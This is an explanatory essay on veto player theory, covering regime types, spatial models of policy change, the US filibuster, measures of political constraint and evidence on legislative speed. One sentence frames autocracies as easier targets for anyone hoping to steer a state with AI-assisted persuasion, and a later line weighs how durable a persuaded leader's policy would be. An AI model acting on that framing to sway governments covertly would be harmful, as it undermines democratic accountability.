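# Veto players, separation of powers and regime type: how many people must be persuaded before policy changes

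## What veto players are and how political systems differ

Political scientists use veto player theory to try to explain why some states change their policies easily and others hardly at all. Veto players are the people or groups whose consent is needed to change a policy. A state might have only one, such as a single ruler. It might instead need the consent of a president and majorities in two chambers of a legislature, or of the leaders of three parties that govern together and agree on little.

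The political scientist George Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, uses the term "veto player" for each person or body that must agree before the status quo, the policy now in force, can change. If any of them refuses, the status quo remains. Institutional veto players are those named in the constitution, such as the president, the House of Representatives and the Senate in the United States. Partisan veto players arise from party politics. When several parties govern in coalition, for example, each can usually stop a measure it dislikes. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) quotes a Danish party leader on life inside a coalition: "We could stop everything we did not like."

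Tsebelis argues in the 1995 article that, under a constitution, the agreement of the institutional veto players is both necessary and sufficient for a change of policy. The agreement of coalition parties is, strictly speaking, neither. Members of parliament may vote down what their leaders agreed, as Italian deputies did by secret ballot until the government introduced open voting in 1988. A government can also sometimes pass a policy without the agreement of every coalition party by finding the votes elsewhere. Five parties shared power in Italy in the 1980s, although two of them, the Christian Democrats and the Socialists, had a majority of seats between them. Tsebelis still counts the other three as veto players because, he argues, a partner whom the others ignore can resign and force them to form a new government. This is a judgment about how coalitions behave rather than a written rule,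 and some critics of the theory reject it.

### How constitutions divide power

In a parliamentary system, such as Britain's or Germany's, voters elect a parliament, and the prime minister and cabinet stay in office only while a majority of its members tolerates them. In a presidential system, such as the American one, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, and neither can ordinarily remove the other over a policy disagreement.

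The difference also affects who writes the proposals. An agenda setter makes a proposal that the others can only accept or reject, so it can choose the version it likes best among those they would accept. Tsebelis argues in the 2002 book that the government sets the agenda in parliamentary systems and the legislature does in presidential systems. Legislatures therefore have more say over the content of laws in presidential systems than in parliamentary ones, contrary to the usual impression of strong presidents and strong parliaments.

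Separation of powers means that different bodies make the law, carry it out and judge disputes under it, and that each can check the others. Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French theorist whose work shaped the idea, wrote that the two parts of a legislature check each other "by the mutual privilege of refusing". The separation is weaker in a parliamentary system because the majority that passes the laws also keeps the government in office.

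A legislature may have one chamber or two. A second chamber is a veto player only if it can block a bill. In Britain and Austria, the lower chamber can ultimately overrule the upper, so Tsebelis does not count the upper chamber as a veto player.

A federal state, such as Germany or the United States, divides authority between a central government and regional ones, and the constitution protects the regions' share. In a unitary state, the central government holds final legal authority and can take back powers it has given to regional governments. Federal states often have a second chamber that represents the regions, and this is the main way federalism adds veto players to national lawmaking.

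Judicial review is the power of courts to strike down laws or executive acts. Unlike the other arrangements, it normally happens after the decision and only if someone brings a case. American and German courts can strike down a national statute, while British courts can annul a minister's decision but not an Act of Parliament.

A label such as "presidential" or "multiparty" is not enough to tell how many veto players a country has. In Tsebelis's examples, Italy is parliamentary with many parties and the United States is presidential with two, yet both have several veto players. Greece and the United Kingdom have different party systems, but each has typically had only one veto player because a single party governed alone.

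### Democracies and autocracies

Political scientists call a democracy consolidated when its main actors all accept elections and constitutional limits as the only way to hold power. A party that loses an election in such a democracy goes into opposition rather than calling on the army. Consolidation depends on what these actors accept, so it is harder to observe than a second chamber, and a country can lose it.

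Autocracies are usually classified by who controls policy and appointments. In a party autocracy, the leadership of a ruling party does, as in Vietnam. In a military autocracy, it is a group of officers, as in Myanmar, and in a monarchy, a royal family, as in Saudi Arabia. In a personalist autocracy, one leader controls both, largely unconstrained by a party or an army, as Muammar Gaddafi did in Libya. Real regimes mix these types. A leader who came to power through a party may gradually gain personal control of it, so the shift to personalist rule can be hard to date.

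The best-known current count of regimes sorts them differently. Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks several thousand experts to score political institutions country by country. By its measure the world had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, as Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, report. Many countries lie close to the line, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95 and the number of autocracies from 84 to 105. V-Dem divides each group in two:

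- Liberal democracies (31 countries) combine free and fair elections with legislative and judicial checks on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law.
- Electoral democracies (56) hold free and fair elections but fall short on those further protections.
- Electoral autocracies (57) hold multiparty elections without enough freedom of expression, freedom of association or fairness for the elections to count as democratic.
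- Closed autocracies (35) hold no multiparty election for the executive.

Germany is a liberal democracy on this scale. The United States lost that status in 2025, for the first time in over fifty years, and is now an electoral democracy, the category below. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, ranking it 51st of 179 countries. The V-Dem steering committee gives an uncertainty range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new score, and Nord and colleagues note that the country might still belong in the higher category. They classify the United Kingdom the same way.

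These categories do not measure the number of veto players. Britain and the United States share a category, though Britain has a single veto player and the United States has several. V-Dem does not measure consolidation either, and the American case is a reason not to treat consolidation as permanent.

### Who must agree to an ordinary law

The table shows whose consent an ordinary national law needs in three democracies and a personalist autocracy. It excludes constitutional amendments, which usually need more consent, and court rulings, which come later.

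| State | Whose agreement the law needs | Who can delay it, or object and lose |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A majority of the House of Commons, which a single governing party usually controls | The House of Lords can delay most bills but not block them; the monarch's assent is a formality |
| Germany | The parties in the governing coalition and a majority of the Bundestag, the elected chamber; for some kinds of law also the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments | On all other laws the Bundesrat can object, and the Bundestag can override it |
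| United States | Majorities of the House and the Senate, and the president; Senate rules on ending debate can raise the bar above a majority | The president can veto a bill, and two-thirds of both chambers can override the veto |
| Personalist autocracy | The leader | A cabinet or parliament may vote, but cannot in practice refuse |

In Germany, the number of veto players depends on the subject of the bill. The constitution lists the laws that need the Bundesrat's consent, including many that affect the finances or administration of the states. On other laws, the Bundesrat can still come close to a veto. If it objects by a two-thirds majority, the Bundestag needs two-thirds to overturn the objection, according to a note in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, and a governing coalition seldom has that many votes.

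The first and last rows have the same count because a British government with a disciplined majority is one veto player, and so is a dictator. Tsebelis treats the two together in the 1995 article, arguing that where one person decides, policy follows that person's preferences and changes when those preferences change or someone else takes over. But a prime minister has to keep several hundred members of parliament voting together and then face an election, and Tsebelis locates the difference between democracies and other regimes in this competition over who sets the agenda. Still, because it has only one veto player, a personalist autocracy can look like the easier target for anyone who hopes to steer a state with AI-assisted persuasion.

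A table of formal powers can also overstate the obstacles to policy change. The formal powers listed for the United States were the same in 2025 as in 2024, yet V-Dem's score for legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61. Nord and colleagues argue that it fell because Congress, controlled by the president's own party, gave up much of its role. By their count, the president signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The comparison is rough because an order and a law are not equivalent, but it does show that policy can sometimes change without the consent an ordinary law needs.

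### Whether policy can change, and how long it takes

The question "How fast can this state change its policy?" can refer to three different periods. Adoption time runs from the first serious proposal to the binding decision. Implementation time is how long officials then need to carry out the decision by writing detailed rules, hiring people and spending the money. Reversal time is how long it takes to undo the policy once somebody wants it gone. A decree may take an afternoon to adopt and years to implement, and the next ruler may cancel it as quickly as it was adopted.

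All three differ from policy stability, which is the difficulty of making a significant change to the status quo. Tsebelis defines it through the winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. The number and positions of the veto players shape this set. If the winset is empty, policy cannot change until a veto player's preferences change or someone else replaces that player. If it is small, only modest changes are possible, and the players may not bother with them when changing a policy takes a lot of time, effort or money.

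A large winset makes policy change possible but does not guarantee it, and without that potential policy cannot change, as Tsebelis notes in the 1995 article. Many veto players who are far apart will therefore produce stability, but a single veto player may change policy often or leave it as it was. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* (2013), in *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, makes clear that the framework behind this basic result leaves out the order and timing of decisions, so a large winset does not show when change will happen. Predicting the speed of change also requires facts about procedure, urgency and the calendar.

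British lawmaking shows how much those facts matter, because the number of veto players stays at one while the time needed to pass a law varies enormously. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, Parliament met specially to debate a bill to save a steel plant, and both chambers passed it the same day. Bills take longer when the House of Lords resists. Under two laws of 1911 and 1949, the government can pass most bills without the Lords, but the Commons must pass the bill in two successive sessions, with at least a year between set stages. In practice this means a delay of at least 13 months, according to *The Parliament Acts*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Bills on tax and spending can go through after one month, while a bill that starts in the Lords, or one that would extend a parliament beyond five years, cannot use this route. Governments have completed the longer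 procedure only four times since the 1949 Act, most recently for the Hunting Act 2004, partly because the Lords see little point in defeating a bill that will come back and pass without them.

Delay can nonetheless have the same effect as a veto. The Commons passed a bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales, but it ran out of time in the Lords after a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments. *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament* (Macdonald, 2026) recounts accusations of a filibuster. Another member of parliament introduced an almost identical bill in June 2026, and the Commons voted it down on September 11, as the Associated Press reported in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026). The vote was 286 to 270, according to Evangelicals Now's *MPs vote against assisted suicide bill*. The Lords had no formal power to stop the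 bill, but the delay gave the Commons, the only body whose agreement the bill required, time to reach a different decision.

Reversing a policy generally requires the same kind of agreement as adopting it. Once an American law has passed, it becomes the status quo, and repealing it takes the House, the Senate and the president again, or two-thirds of both chambers. An executive order is quicker to make, but a later president can revoke it alone. Where one leader decides everything, a policy is secure only while that leader supports it and stays in power, so someone who persuaded the leader in a month could lose the policy just as quickly to the next person with access.

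## How the number and positions of veto players limit change

Two states that need the consent of the same number of people can still differ widely in how easily their policies change, depending on how far apart those people's preferences are and where the present policy falls among them. Tsebelis's theory uses a spatial model, in which policies are points and disagreement is the distance between them.

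### A worked example

Suppose a policy, such as the strictness of a rule on air pollution, can take any value from 0 to 10. Each veto player has an ideal point, the value that player would choose alone. In the model, players always prefer the policy nearer to their ideal point and are indifferent between two policies equally far from it. A player at 4 is indifferent between 2 and 6 and prefers anything in between. If the status quo is 2, this player will accept any policy between 2 and 6. In general, a player with ideal point *i* who faces a status quo *q* will accept anything between *q* and 2*i* − *q*, the point equally far from *i* on the other side. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, calls this range the player's preferred-to set.

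If three veto players hold positions 4, 6 and 9, a new policy must lie within the range each will accept, because any of them can block it. The winset is the overlap of these three ranges.

| Status quo | Player at 4 accepts | Player at 6 accepts | Player at 9 accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 6 |
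| 3 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 9 | 3 to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| 5 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 10 | Nothing |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 2 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |

With the status quo at 2, the player at 4 is the binding veto player, because this player will accept nothing above 6 while the other two would go higher. With the status quo at 5, the player at 4 wants a lower value and the other two want a higher one, so any move leaves someone worse off. The same is true of any status quo from 4 to 9, the gridlock interval. With the status quo at 10, all three want a lower value, and the player at 9 becomes the binding one.

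Removing the player at 6 would not change the last column in any row. If the players at 4 and 9 both prefer a new policy to the old one, they are both on the new policy's side of the midpoint between the two policies. Any player between 4 and 9 is then on that side too, and also prefers the new policy. Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed.

### Number, distance and cohesion

In his 1995 article, Tsebelis derives three general results from this geometry. One is that adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, because a new player can block policies but cannot make the others accept anything they would have refused. In the example, adding a player at 7 would change nothing. Adding one at 1 would extend the gridlock interval to run from 1 to 9, and the status quo of 2, previously open to change, would become fixed.

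Policy is also harder to change when the players are further apart. Two players at 1 and 9 block more changes than the three at 4, 6 and 9, which is why Tsebelis warns in the 2002 book that simply counting veto players can mislead.

Decisions often involve more than one issue. In Tsebelis's 1995 example, legislators choose a defence budget and a social security budget together. Each player's ideal point is then a point on a plane, the policies the player accepts fill a circle around it, and the winset is the area where the circles overlap. The other players absorb a player whose ideal point lies inside the area enclosed by theirs, such as the triangle between three ideal points. Players' positions also vary by issue. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) gives the example of Social Democrats and Christian Democrats who govern together and agree on pensions but not on religious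 schooling. Such a coalition can change pension law and leave school law as it is.

The third result concerns cohesion, meaning how closely the members of a party or chamber agree. A divided body that decides by majority can form different majorities for different packages, so it will accept some policies that a single person at its centre would refuse. If the body's centre is at distance *d* from the status quo, every policy it could accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre, where *r* is small for a cohesive body and zero for one person. Less cohesion therefore leaves more room for change, though usually only slightly more, because *r* tends to shrink as the number of members with distinct views grows. Tsebelis uses this extra room to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed in Congress while small changes to health policy passed later.

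A change in the voting rule can also change the number of veto players. The governments of what is now the European Union used to decide by unanimity in practice, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced voting by qualified majority, which requires a set share of votes larger than half. In Tsebelis's terms, this turned the governments into one collective player. They adopted hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years. The governments had agreed to the new rule because they already wanted the market, so the rule was probably only part of the reason.

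### Counting the players that matter

To count the veto players in a real state, Tsebelis proposes three steps:

1. List the institutional players whose agreement the constitution requires.
2. Where one stable majority controls an institution, replace the institution with the party or parties that make up the majority.
3. Remove every player whom the others absorb.

The middle step can raise the count of veto players. In a parliament of five parties with a fifth of the seats each, if any three can combine to pass a law, no single party is indispensable and the parliament is one collective veto player. Once three of them form a lasting coalition, each of the three can stop a bill, and the parliament can agree on less than before. For a German law that needs the Bundesrat's consent, the analyst would start with the parties governing in the Bundestag and add any other party whose votes are needed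 for a Bundesrat majority.

The French president's power to refuse to sign government ordinances, which have the force of law, illustrates absorption. This power seldom matters when the president and the parliamentary majority come from the same side. In 1986 a right-wing majority faced a Socialist president, François Mitterrand, who would not sign. The government then reduced the number of veto players by passing the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which the president could not veto.

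By the same reasoning, the American count would shrink from three to about one if a single party held the presidency, the House and the Senate, and all its members wanted the same thing. The three institutions would then occupy one point, and any two of them would be redundant. American parties have never been that uniform. Tsebelis therefore treats the United States as a case of three veto players whose distances vary. He describes them as close together but not identical in 1993 and 1994, when Democrats held all three institutions but Clinton's health plan still failed.

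An absorbed veto player keeps its formal power, and an election can make that power matter again. Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers in 2025 and 2026. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa 2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections by flipping nine Republican seats. When the new Congress meets, the number of veto players, counting each party as one, will rise from one to two without any change to the constitution.

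### The advantage of making the proposal

The agenda setter chooses which policy in the winset passes. With the status quo at 2, an agenda setter at 4 can pass 4, while one at 9 proposes something just short of 6, the most that the player at 4 will accept. If the status quo is 0, they can get 4 and almost 8 respectively, a much wider gap. If it is 5, neither can change it. The right to propose therefore matters most when everyone dislikes the present policy, and makes no difference in gridlock.

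Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, review a family of models that began with work by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal in 1978. When everyone knows everyone else's preferences, the proposer never sends a bill that will fail, so nobody casts a veto, but the power to veto still affects the law. In the example, an agenda setter at 9 who needed nobody's consent would choose 9, and the unused veto of the player at 4 keeps the result below 6. The rarity of vetoes therefore does not show that the veto is weak. Cameron and McCarty also report David Primo's finding that letting the proposer try again after each veto does not change the outcome, provided preferences are known.

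When the proposer has to guess, vetoes do occur, and a change that everyone wanted may fail. Miller shows how a legislature that passes its favourite bill without anticipating a veto can end up with no change. If an agenda setter at 9 proposed 9, the player at 4 would veto it, being closer to the status quo of 2 than to 9. The policy would stay at 2, although all three players would have preferred 3, 4 or 5 to 2.

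Threats can also reduce the proposer's advantage. If the others believed that the player at 4 would reject anything except 4, the agenda setter at 9 would do better to offer 4 than to keep 2. The basic model excludes such commitments because the player who made the threat would still gain by accepting an offer of 5.

### Supermajorities and the filibuster

A rule that requires more than a simple majority moves the decisive vote away from the middle of a chamber. Suppose the middle senator prefers a policy of 4, the status quo is 5.5, and the senator whose vote would complete a majority of sixty prefers 6. A simple majority could lower the policy to 4, but a sixty-vote rule would prevent any reduction because the senator at 6 prefers to keep 5.5. The more widely the members are spread, the further the sixtieth vote lies from the middle and the less can pass, whereas disagreement has the opposite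 effect under majority rule.

Some bodies need a supermajority in practice without having adopted a supermajority rule. If a law needs the votes of more than half of all members and a quarter of them are absent, it needs more than two-thirds of those present. If a third are absent, it needs more than three-quarters. A party that votes against everything also raises the share of the other members who must agree. In a parliament of six equal parties, a majority takes four, so if one party always refuses, four of the remaining five must agree.

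The United States Senate is the best-known case. Its members can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop them. Forty-one can therefore defeat a measure that the other 59 support. Mesa notes that a senator once had to hold the floor and keep talking, but now only has to object. Bills on spending and taxes can pass by simple majority under a special budget procedure, and the Senate no longer applies the sixty-vote rule to most presidential nominees.

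Tsebelis relies on this rule to explain a finding that seems to contradict his theory. If veto players matter, Congress should pass fewer significant laws under divided government, when different parties hold the presidency and at least one chamber. David Mayhew counted significant laws in a 1991 study and found no meaningful difference between divided and unified periods. Tsebelis replies that the filibuster gives the minority party a veto even when the other party controls the presidency and both chambers, so American government is in a sense always divided. A bill with enough support from both parties to pass the Senate is also unlikely to be vetoed by the president, and if it is, Congress can probably override the veto. Unified and divided governments should therefore pass similar numbers of significant laws.

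Keith Krehbiel, another political scientist, developed a related theory. *Pivotal Politics*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, summarises it as saying that the deciding vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, so gridlock is normal under unified government too. Both explanations fit recent decades better than earlier ones. Mayhew's study begins in 1946, and senators used the filibuster sparingly until the 1970s, so the filibuster can hardly explain all of his result.

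President Trump spent part of 2026 pressing Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster and pass a voter identification bill, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). The filibuster was still in force on December 1, which suggests that a president's own party can be far from acting as one player with him. A simple majority of senators could end it by setting a new precedent, and Democrats, who will be four votes short of 60, are now debating whether to do so.

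Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) argues that abolishing the filibuster might gain Democrats little before 2029, because Trump could veto what they passed. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote, which is more than the sixty votes needed to end a filibuster, so for any bill the president opposes, his veto would remain the binding constraint even without the sixty-vote rule.

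### Why long stability can end suddenly

Gradual shifts in opinion need not produce gradual changes in policy. In the earlier example, the status quo is 5 and the players are at 4, 6 and 9. If the player at 4 drifts to 4.5 and then to 4.9, nothing can pass. Once that player reaches 5.5, all three want a higher value, and any policy between 5 and 6 can pass. In the model, the result is the same whether the player changed their mind, perhaps because someone persuaded them, or lost an election to a successor with different views. If the first player stayed below 5, policy would remain stuck even if the player at 6 moved to 8.

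A new president can make many policies movable at once. An adambrown.info summary of Krehbiel's book describes a brief burst of activity as the new government deals with all of these policies, followed by a long period in which few movable policies remain. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a moderate status quo is hard to move, but when policy does change, the change is often large.

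Events can also move the status quo even when the players' positions don't change. A minimum wage fixed in dollars loses value as prices rise, even if nobody amends the law. If inflation moved such a policy from 5 to 2 on the scale, the winset would go from empty to including every policy between 2 and 6. Expiry dates have a similar effect. If a law lapses unless the players renew it, the alternative to agreement is whatever follows. Players who could never amend a policy at 5 will all accept something new if the alternative is 0. For this reason, Tsebelis acknowledges that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo".

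Policy stability may even help to cause later policy change. Tsebelis argues that a coalition that cannot respond to a shock is more likely to fall, and that a presidential system in the same position may give way to another regime, because voters and parliament cannot easily replace the president between elections. In either case, the new veto players may agree on changes that the old ones had blocked.

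A shock can change the positions of veto players as well as the policy, which makes its effects hard to predict. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, Labor governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts of their own, though such parties did not usually favour lower taxes for the rich. Tsebelis saw this as an example of single-party governments adapting easily. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, objects that this does not explain why they wanted the cuts. He argues that finance ministers had changed their beliefs about what high tax rates would achieve. He also notes that Australia had a second veto player, its Senate, but argues that views there had converged as well, so the additional veto made no difference.

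### What the model assumes, and Ganghof's criticisms

The calculations above assume that players know one another's ideal points, care only about policy and cannot pay each other for consent. Each assumption sometimes fails, and the consequences depend on which one does.

Side payments are the most damaging to the theory's predictions. A player who blocks a change in pollution rules might accept it in return for a new railway, and players who care about different issues can trade support across them. Ganghof observes that unless such trades are assumed away, almost nothing general follows about veto players, because even a large number of them could easily agree. Tsebelis had already conceded in the 2002 book that these trades happen, but he excluded them because including them would make nearly every outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. This is a good reason to leave trades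 out of the analysis, but it does not show that they are rare. A gridlock interval is therefore best read as the range where policy will stay fixed unless somebody finds a bargain that involves something other than the issue itself.

Politicians also care about winning office. An opposition party may reject a policy it mildly prefers because voters would credit the government with the success. Ganghof expresses this as a sacrifice ratio: the greatest distance from its ideal point that a party will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is 1. If the ratio falls to 0.6 for the player at 4, with the status quo at 2, that player will accept only policies between 2.8 and 5.2 instead of anything from 2 to 6. A small coalition party anxious to stay in government may have a ratio above 1. At 1.5, the same player would accept a move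 from a status quo of 5 to as far as 5.5, which the basic model rules out.

This affects the number of veto players, because Tsebelis counts a single party governing without a majority as one. He reasons that such a party usually stands near the centre and can find votes on either side. If opposition parties demand more than a marginal improvement, as Ganghof suggests, they have a real veto and the count is too low. In his 2002 book, Tsebelis defends his approach by arguing that politicians compete through the policies they propose, so policy matters to them whether they seek office or hold firm beliefs. Ganghof accepts that seeking office and pursuing policy are connected, but doubts that the wish for office affects a party's behaviour only through its choice of policy.

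Ganghof complains more broadly that analysts have too much freedom in deciding who the veto players are and what they want. He cites a study of pension reform which found that the British government made concessions even though it faced no other veto player. The study then divided the government into several players to explain the concessions. Players with the same formal power may also behave differently. A large opposition party that controls a second chamber may block bills to make the government fail, while the small parties that have often held the balance of power in Australia's Senate gain less from obstruction because they cannot hope to govern.

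Tsebelis's 1995 article offers a partial reply. Additional players such as interest groups and armies vary from issue to issue, and he expects these variations to cancel out across many issues and long periods. A study of a single case must identify every relevant player, so predicting one decision in one state is harder. Inaction can also have causes that a map of the players' positions would not reveal. LegBranch's *The Senate is gridlocked but not for the reason you might think* argues that senators sometimes fail to pass a bill because they are unwilling to make the effort.

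Ganghof concludes that the theory may be better regarded as a coherent framework than as something evidence could refute. He suspects that if a test went badly, researchers would blame their measures of the players' preferences and keep the theory. *Vetospieler und Institutionen*, a later German handbook chapter (Ganghof and Schulze 2015), accordingly discusses the pure theory separately from its application and testing. The geometry is sound given its assumptions, but applying it requires some knowledge of the players' preferences that is not inferred from whether they agreed.

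## Whether more veto players slow policy in democracies

To test veto player theory, researchers need to measure both how constrained a government is and how much, or how quickly, it changes policy. They disagree about how to measure constraint, and they have mostly counted laws rather than timed them. Much of the evidence is therefore about how much policy changes, and only a small part is about how quickly.

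### Measuring constraint

Witold Henisz, a management scholar at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, built one of the most widely used measures, the political constraints index. The index, described in *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (Henisz 2005), starts from three branches of government that may be able to block a policy: the executive, the lower chamber and the upper chamber. It covers more than 200 countries, some from 1800. Because Henisz has no direct data on what each branch wanted, he assumes that the branches' preferred policies and the status quo fall at random on a line from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the average length of the part of the line where the branches could agree to a change.

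An executive who needs nobody's consent has a constraint score of 0. If there is also one legislative chamber, the executive, the chamber and the status quo can fall in six orders along a policy line. In two of these, the status quo lies in the middle, so nothing can change and the constraint is 1. In the other four, both players want to move policy in the same direction and can agree on about half of the line, so the constraint is one half. The average of the six is two-thirds. A second chamber raises the score only to four-fifths, because each additional veto player adds less than the one before.

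Henisz then adjusts the score for party control, using the probability that two legislators picked at random belong to different parties. Suppose the executive's party or coalition controls the only chamber. If one party's large majority brings this probability down to one quarter, the score is a quarter of two-thirds, or one-sixth. If the coalition is fragmented and the probability is three-quarters, the score is one half. When the opposition controls the chamber, Henisz reverses the calculation, because a united opposition can block more than a divided one.

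Oddly, this adjustment means that the American score would barely change if control of a closely divided Senate passed from one party to the other. In an evenly split two-party chamber the probability is about one half, so the calculation gives the same result whether or not the president's party controls the chamber. By Henisz's formulas, an evenly split Congress scores about 0.4 whether the president's party controls both chambers, one or neither.

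Henisz acknowledges that he leaves out the right to make proposals, the cost of reaching decisions, the political role of armies and churches, and informal institutions. According to QoG's *Political Constraints Index V*, a second version of the index adds the courts and regional governments. According to Jahn's *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics* (2013), Tsebelis objects that courts do not always have a veto, and that the second version counts federalism twice because upper chambers often already represent the regions.

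A simpler measure is Checks, a variable in the Database of Political Institutions (DPI) that counts the actors who can block policy. *New Tools in Comparative Political Economy* (Beck, Clarke and colleagues, 2001) introduced the database with data on 177 countries. Cruz, Keefer and colleagues (2025), in *DPI2023 Database of Political Institutions*, set Checks to 1 wherever the legislature has no effective power, so a personalist ruler and a military council would both score 1. A count also leaves out how much the players disagree. The DPI and the Political Constraint Index (POLCON) both describe each country as it stood on January 1, so if a coalition collapses in February, the score changes only in the following year. Both had new releases in 2025. Cruz and colleagues corrected many older entries, and Wharton's *The Political Constraint Index (POLCON) Dataset* lists important updates to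 the veto point data, so the scores in older studies may differ from the current ones.

Ideological range, the distance between the two veto players furthest apart, is the measure closest to Tsebelis's theory. On a single left-right scale, only the range should matter, because any change that both outermost players accept is also acceptable to the players between them. Researchers have to decide who the veto players are and estimate their positions from expert surveys or election manifestos. Jahn notes that Tsebelis used expert ratings that stay fixed over time and, having none for Swiss parties, substituted Finnish data. The range also leaves out the position of the status quo and any disagreement that does not follow left-right lines.

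The choice of measure can change the result of a test. Among rich democracies since 1950, Jahn finds a correlation of only 0.40 between Henisz's three-branch index and Tsebelis's range. A correlation of 1 means two measures always move together, and 0 means they are unrelated. He concludes that tests of Tsebelis's theory that rely on Henisz's index are invalid. Jahn's own version of the range, which uses manifestos, correlates with Tsebelis's at only 0.58.

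### Counting laws and reforms

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested the theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries from 1981 to 1991, using an International Labour Organization database and a legal encyclopedia. Governments produced fewer significant laws when their parties were further apart, and more when they lasted longer or differed more from the previous government.

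The sample contained only 75 significant laws, an average of five per country over the whole period, so a few more or fewer could have affected the result. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, also point out that when Tsebelis separated the types of government, the effect remained statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, which would lose their majority if any party left.

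Angelova and colleagues' review shows that later studies disagree. Tsebelis and Chang found that budgets in 19 countries changed less when the veto players were further apart. A study of significant bills in Ireland from 1949 to 2000 found only a slight effect. A study of the ratification of 52 international labour conventions by 17 countries found no effect.

Angelova and colleagues then assembled a far larger sample. They coded more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and checked them against more than 200 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. This produced about 5,600 reform measures in social, labour, tax and economic policy, introduced by 13 Western European governments between roughly 1985 and 2005. The researchers counted every concrete change separately, even when several belonged to one law. For example, one sentence about Germany's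 Hartz labour market reforms yielded two measures: a subsidy for hiring older unemployed people and looser employment protection for them. The count therefore measures how many changes a government made, but not how long each one took.

The researchers compared governments within the same country, which removes the influence of lasting national features such as the electoral system. Across all types of government, the distance between the governing parties had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. Governments introduced about a quarter more measures in years when the economy shrank. They also introduced more measures when their position was further from the average position of the governments in office over the previous four years, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the status quo.

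Minimal winning cabinets were again the exception. As the distance between their parties rose from its lowest to its highest value, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14, probably because such a cabinet needs the votes of all its parties and no others. The researchers followed Tsebelis in counting every governing party as a veto player and no opposition party. The results suggest that this is wrong for minority governments and for coalitions with more parties than they need for a majority.

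The exception is more credible because Tsebelis had found the same pattern in different data. It also limits the theory considerably, since only 53 percent of the observations came from minimal winning cabinets. The main analysis left out second chambers and presidents because, in these countries, they can veto a law only under restricted conditions, and it is hard to identify those conditions for each reform.

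### How long bills take

The most direct evidence on speed comes from Däubler's *Veto Players and Welfare State Change* (2008). It covers 341 bills on pensions, family benefits and other social entitlements that cabinets or members of governing parties introduced in Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom between 1987 and 2003. Däubler measured the time from each bill's introduction to its adoption. Rejected and expired bills have no adoption date, but his method, event history analysis, still counts the time they went without passing. The estimates therefore combine delay and failure, so a factor that slows bills down also appears to make them less likely to pass.

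The results depended on who had introduced the bill. Members of governing parties introduced 195 bills outside the cabinet, and about a quarter became law. These bills took longer, or were more likely to fail, when more parties were in government and when those parties were further apart. The same was true when the opposition controlled a second chamber whose consent the bill required. An opposition majority in a chamber without a veto made no detectable difference. The cabinet introduced the other 146 bills, of which 96 percent passed, and none of these factors affected them.

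Däubler's main explanation is that ministers settle their disagreements before they introduce a bill. Veto players may still cause delay at this earlier stage, which he could not measure. A divided coalition could therefore take much longer overall to adopt a bill, even if parliament handles it at the usual speed. Ministers may also avoid proposing bills that would meet resistance, or hand them to members of parliament to introduce.

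Däubler's study covers three countries, but its estimate of the effect of an additional party comes entirely from Belgium, where between four and six parties governed together. Germany had two governing parties and Britain had one throughout the period, and Däubler's method removes fixed differences between countries. The number of parties predicted delay slightly better than the distance between them, the reverse of what Tsebelis's theory would suggest. Däubler interprets only the direction of the effects, so his study does not show how many days of delay an additional veto player adds.

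Other research on timing is mixed. Däubler reports that Martin and Vanberg found that bills in Germany and the Netherlands took longer when they concerned issues that divided the coalition. Becker and Saalfeld found no delay from veto players, but they assumed that veto players affect government bills and private bills alike, which could have hidden the difference that Däubler found. Jahn cites Becker and Saalfeld's estimate that the legislative process took four to five months on average in 17 Western European parliaments, and adds that bills often take two or even three years.

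Britain's Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act went from introduction to royal assent in one day in April 2025. It let ministers direct steel companies to keep their plants running. Major American statutes often take a year or more from the first proposal. President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act, his health insurance law, fourteen months after taking office. He signed the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation thirteen months after his administration published its plan.

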